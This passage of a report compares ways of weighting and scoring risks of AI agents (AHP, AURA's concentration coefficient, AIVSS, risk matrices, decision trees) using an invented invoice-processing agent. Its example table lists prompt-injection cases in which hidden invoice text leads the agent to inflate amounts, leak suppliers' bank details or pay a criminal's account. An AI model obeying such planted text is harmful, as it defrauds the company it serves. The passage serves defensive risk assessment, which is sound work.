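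The survey's main finding is that 26 of the 55 papers report no statistic that corrects agreement for chance. This doesn't estimate the rate across the whole field, because Caban selected papers to cover particular failings and five of the 55 had not rated anything. Caban also puts the share of papers with a missing, unsuitable or incomplete statistic at 80%, but the four coders' individual figures ranged from 61% to 84%. The count of 26 is more reliable because it required much less judgement.

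Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for risk scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. The AP2 raters' alpha of 0.802 is just above the higher threshold, though its wide confidence interval leaves that in doubt. These thresholds are also proposals, but they are at least stricter for scores with greater consequences.

Likelihood is the hardest axis to observe, because past frauds are a poor guide to what an attacker will do once the defences change. Tests don't measure it either. Zhang and colleagues warn that their failure rates don't show how often failures happen in real use, since the tester deliberately returns to weak spots. A company can more easily rate what the attacker needs, such as access, skill or money. It should call that axis "difficulty", so that nobody multiplies the rating by a loss and mistakes the result for an expected cost.

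### Ways to set the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice, and *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) uses them for its main results. The paper rates, from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, documents that language models write for investment banks. Ahuja argues that no plausible weights would change the main pattern, in which three commercial models score between 4.09 and 4.31 and an open model scores 3.15. The argument is convincing for the open model's last place, but the top two models are only 0.01 apart, so a small change in the weights could easily swap them.

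The next simplest way to set weights is expert judgement. Ahuja also supplies default weights for five kinds of work, based on practitioners' experience rather than data. Numerical consistency has a weight of 0.25 when the model extracts facts from a document, but 0.05 when it searches for relevant passages. The difference is sensible, but even 0.25 may be too low for an invoice. If the model got the amount badly wrong, scoring 0 for numerical consistency and 5 for everything else, the total would still be 3.75 out of 5. Any weighted sum lets good ratings compensate for an unacceptable one, so a company may also need a minimum rating on some axes.

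The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) gives expert judgement more structure by having an expert compare the axes two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important). For example, the invoice company's finance director might consider impact twice as important as likelihood and three times as important as irreversibility, and likelihood twice as important as irreversibility.

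| | Impact | Likelihood | Irreversibility | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 0.54 |
| Likelihood | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Irreversibility | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

The geometric mean of each row is the cube root of the product of its three numbers. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means, 3.37, gives the weight for that row.

The director's answers don't quite fit together. If impact is twice as important as likelihood, and likelihood twice as important as irreversibility, impact should be four times as important as irreversibility, not three. AHP measures the size of such contradictions:

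1. For each row, multiply the three comparisons by the weights of their columns, add the results, and divide by the row's own weight. With unrounded weights, the average for the three rows is 3.009. Perfectly consistent answers would give 3, the number of axes.
2. The consistency index is (3.009 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.0046.
3. The consistency ratio divides this by 0.58, the average index for random answers about three axes. The result is 0.008, far below the usual limit of 0.10.

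If the director had instead called irreversibility three times as important as impact, the answers would have been circular and the ratio would have been 0.63. The weights would still have looked reasonable, at 0.29, 0.33 and 0.38, so the check is worth doing. However, it shows only whether the director's answers agree with one another.

Asking the director "Is impact more important than irreversibility?" can also mislead, because the question has no clear answer until the director knows whether the top of the impact scale is $50,000 or $5 million. It is better to ask whether moving from the bottom to the top of the impact scale would be worse than doing the same on the irreversibility scale.

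AHP becomes laborious when there are many axes. Seven axes need 21 comparisons from each expert, and the ten factors in AIVSS would need 45. In the best-worst method, each expert picks the most and least important axes and compares the others only with those two. This takes 11 comparisons for seven axes and 17 for ten, but for three axes it takes as many as AHP.

Ahuja lists two methods that need no experts. Principal component analysis finds the combination of dimensions along which the scores differ most, and entropy weighting gives more weight to dimensions whose scores vary more. Both measure how much the scores vary, not how important each dimension is. If every design the company was considering could send money to a stranger, all would get the top rating for that danger, and either method would give it no weight.

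Ahuja considers regression on real decisions the most rigorous method. The company records which outputs its reviewers accept or reject, then finds the weights that best predict those decisions. These weights reflect what reviewers accept, which isn't necessarily what is safe. If a busy clerk approves nearly every draft, the company has almost no rejections to learn from. It would be better to fit the weights to actual losses, but doing this well requires many frauds, and a company with that many would need to address the fraud more urgently than its weights.

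Giving higher risk levels strict priority over lower ones avoids almost all trade-offs between levels. *SkillDRE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights a scanner's high-, medium- and low-risk findings at 10,000, 1,000 and 100, so one high-risk finding outweighs nine medium-risk ones. Ten medium-risk findings score the same as one high-risk finding, so the priority is strict only while the counts stay small.

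### AURA and concentrated risk

The weights so far stay the same whatever the agent is doing. AURA, from October 2025, also gives weights to the contexts of an action, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user. Each dimension's score is a weighted average across its contexts, and AURA then combines the dimensions:

- gamma = the sum, over all dimensions, of dimension weight × average score across contexts
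- normalised gamma = 100 × gamma ÷ total of the dimension weights

Suppose the irreversibility of a payment scores 0.4 in the context "known supplier" and 1 in the context "new bank account". If the two contexts count equally, the dimension scores 0.7. If the new account gets 90% of the weight, the dimension scores 0.94. The context weights within a dimension add up to 1, so an assessor can't inflate its score by listing more contexts.

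As an example, Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest approving an action automatically if it scores below 30, applying safeguards between 30 and 60, and passing anything higher to a person. In their illustration, a sign-up form that an agent is filling in scores 58, so the agent has to confirm the user's email address and identity before submitting it. The paper names five dimensions but doesn't give their weights. If all five counted equally, doubling the weight of consent, which scores 0.80, would raise the total to 62 and send the form to a person.

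AURA's most useful addition is the concentration coefficient, which measures how unevenly risk is spread across dimensions. It is 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the scores, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 100. Here are two invented actions with four equally weighted dimensions.

| Action | Scores | Normalised gamma | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25 | 0 |
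| B | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 25 | 87 |

Action B resembles the skill that deletes medical records, whose total was low despite a maximum rating. The coefficient shows the difference, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the variance is high. However, their sample thresholds would approve both actions automatically. AURA can trigger human review when variance is high, so a company should apply that test before looking at the total.

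The paper also suggests, again as an example, giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to industry dimensions and 10% to dimensions specific to the action. These weights could hide a serious danger in the same way. If a payment's irreversibility were in the last group, even the highest rating would add at most 10 points out of 100. The paper doesn't report any test of whether higher scores go with more harm.

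### The invoice workflow under three rules

The table below rates one attack at each node of the original invoice workflow to show how much the choice of rule matters. All the ratings are invented. Likelihood, impact and irreversibility run from 1 to 5, and the last column is a CVSS score.

| Node | Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Irreversibility | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Junk emails bury genuine invoices, and the company pays late fees | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5.3 |
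| 2. Extract | A real supplier hides text that inflates the amount | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 3. Look up | Hidden text makes the agent copy other suppliers' bank details into a payment reference | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 4. Draft | Hidden text makes the agent create hundreds of false drafts | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 5. Submit | Hidden text sends a payment to a criminal's account | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8.0 |

The leak at node 3 gets the highest rating for irreversibility because nobody can make the recipient forget the details, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a payment.

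The first rule multiplies likelihood by impact. The second uses the finance director's weights, so the score for node 5 is 0.30 × 2 + 0.54 × 5 + 0.16 × 4 = 3.94. The third applies AIVSS 0.8 with the invoice agent's factor sum of 5.5 and the default settings.

| Node | Likelihood × impact | Weighted sum | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | 8 (third) | 2.60 (fourth) | 7.8 High (joint fourth) |
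| 2. Extract | 9 (second) | 2.84 (third) | 8.6 High (second) |
| 3. Look up | 6 (fourth) | 3.02 (second) | 8.3 High (third) |
| 4. Draft | 4 (fifth) | 1.90 (fifth) | 7.8 High (joint fourth) |
| 5. Submit | 10 (first) | 3.94 (first) | 9.1 Critical (first) |

All three rules rank the payment first and the false drafts last or joint last. Their rankings differ mainly on the leak, which rises from fourth to second when the rule counts irreversibility.

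AIVSS separates the nodes least. Its scores within a band count as equivalent, so it distinguishes only the payment from the other four attacks. A pile of false drafts, which staff can delete, is in the same band as a leak that nobody can undo. The CVSS scores put all four in the Medium band, and the agent's factors then raised them to High.

### Changing one weight

The director might have given irreversibility more weight or none. The next table varies that weight and keeps the ratio of the impact weight to the likelihood weight fixed.

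| Weight of irreversibility | Order of the nodes, highest score first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 0.16 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 0.40 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 0.60 | 3, 5, 2, 1, 4 |

As the weight on irreversibility rises, only node 3 moves up the ranking. It overtakes node 1 at a weight of 0.02, node 2 at 0.11 and node 5, the payment step, at 0.56. Few people would give irreversibility more than half the weight, so the company can be fairly confident about fixing the payment step first.

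The order of nodes 2 and 3 is less certain. They have the same impact, but node 2 scores one point higher for likelihood and node 3 scores three points higher for irreversibility. Node 2 therefore comes first only if likelihood counts more than three times as much as irreversibility. Asking the finance director whether it does would be quicker than debating whether the weight should be 0.10 or 0.16.

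No weights can reverse a comparison in which one node scores at least as high as the other on every axis. Node 1 does so against node 4, so node 4 can tie with it but never pass it. For the same reason, some published sensitivity tests prove less than they seem to. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) uses eight weighted measures to compare two models that answer technical support questions. It reports that on long questions the better model stayed ahead with equal weights and with extra weight on retrieval. But that model was ahead on all eight measures, so no choice of weights could have put it behind.

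The short questions would have been a harder test, because each model led on some measures. By the averages Chhabra and colleagues publish, the order would reverse if the weight for avoiding unsupported claims rose from 0.20 to about 0.38 and the other weights fell in proportion. The result also depends on the judge, since the gap on short questions was statistically significant when a Llama model scored the answers but not when GPT-4 did.

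A change in one rating can matter more than a change in a weight. If the likelihood of the inflated invoice were 4 instead of 3, its likelihood times impact would be 12, which would rank it above the payment to a criminal. Its weighted sum would be 3.14, still well below the payment's 3.94. A company that multiplies likelihood by impact should therefore vary its ratings. Varying the weights would not change the order, because doubling every likelihood doubles every score.

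### The case against arithmetic on ratings

All these calculations treat a rating of 4 as twice a rating of 2, although the scales only put the ratings in order. Suppose that, on the invoice company's scales, a likelihood of 2 means a 1–10% chance each year and 3 means 10–50%, while an impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 and 4 means $100,000 to $1 million.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Score | Average yearly loss |
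|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | $11,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $1,210 |
| B | 9% | $900,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | $81,000 |

The company would deal with risk A first, although risk B costs it 67 times as much on average. The ratings contain no mistakes, but the scales leave out the information needed to put the risks in the right order.

Mistakes of this kind are a well-known weakness of risk matrices, the grids that turn ratings for likelihood and impact into a priority. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox complains that little research has tested whether matrices improve decisions. Many people believe that the ranking in a matrix reflects an underlying quantitative one, according to *Cox's risk matrix theorem and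 its implications for project risk management* (2009), an explanation of the mathematics on the blog Eight to Late. Cox's theorem sets out conditions that a matrix must meet for this to be true.

A risk matrix is most likely to put two risks in the wrong order when one has the higher likelihood and the other has the higher impact. This is a problem for scoring agents, because their common failures often do little damage and their worst failures are rare. When one risk is higher on both scales, multiplying the ratings gives the right order even if the steps on the scales are uneven.

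Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute raised similar objections to CVSS. They argued that nobody had properly justified the formula in version 3, and that organisations were using a severity score as if it measured risk. Version 4 replaced that formula with the experts' ranking, which answers part of the first objection. The second still applies whenever a company sorts its flaws by base score alone.

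Defenders of matrices accept much of this. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, lists many limitations and warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. But he says a matrix gives people some consistency in setting priorities, prompts discussion that may be more useful than the rating, and directs managers to the biggest risks. He agrees with most of the critics' findings within their scope, but objects that the critics study the matrix in isolation from the information people put into it.

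Talbot has a point about how people use matrices. A team that argued over the invoice table would probably notice that no person approves the payment, whatever number it wrote down. But that benefit comes from the discussion, and the team could get it without multiplying anything. Talbot's strongest claim for the score itself is that it focuses attention on the biggest risks. The invoice example gives this some support, since three quite different rules put the same node first. Coarse bands are good enough for triage when one risk is far ahead, but they are much less useful for choosing between the second and third, where the three rules disagree.

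A company with real figures can avoid the problem by using dollars and percentages, as in the last table. It won't have percentages for most attacks on agents, but it can still write down ranges and check whether the risks rank in the same order at both ends.

### Decision trees instead of weights

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which the Software Engineering Institute developed, uses a decision tree instead of a total score. The assessor answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. In the version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses, the questions include whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw and whether they could automate the attack. The actions range from tracking the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible.

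OWASP is still drafting its version for agents with partners from industry and universities. OWASP intends companies to use it together with AIVSS, with the severity band as a starting point and the tree turning it into a decision. Until that draft is finished, a company could write a small tree of its own. This invented one has three questions for each node of the invoice workflow:

1. Could the attack cause a loss that the company can't reliably reverse? If not, go to question 3.
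2. Does ordinary code, outside the model's control, check the action before it takes effect? If not, don't release the agent. If it does, release the agent and test the check every month.
3. Could the attack cost the company more than $1,000? If so, fix the weakness in the next release. If not, monitor it.

The payment at node 5 and the leak at node 3 block the release, because no code checks the account or the payment reference. The inflated invoice at node 2 needs a fix in the next release, assuming the supplier could gain more than $1,000. The late fees and false drafts need only monitoring if they cost less than $1,000.

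Likelihood times impact placed the leak fourth, but the tree ranks it as high as the payment. The tree has no weights, yet its first question puts irreversibility ahead of everything else, much as a weight of 10,000 would. Someone who thinks leaked bank details are minor would object, and could say exactly which question to change. The same objection to AIVSS would be harder to make, because its ten factors, with three possible ratings each, have 59,049 combinations, too many for anyone to review. The tree has only four endings, so the finance director can read each one and decide whether it is the right action.

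Because the tree is so simple, it gives the same answer for a leak of one supplier's details as for a leak of 5,000, but different answers for losses of $999 and $1,001. The company could add a question about the number of suppliers, but each added question makes the tree harder to review. Assessors can also disagree about whether the company could "reliably" reverse a payment, so the answers need to be checked for agreement between assessors, just as scores do.
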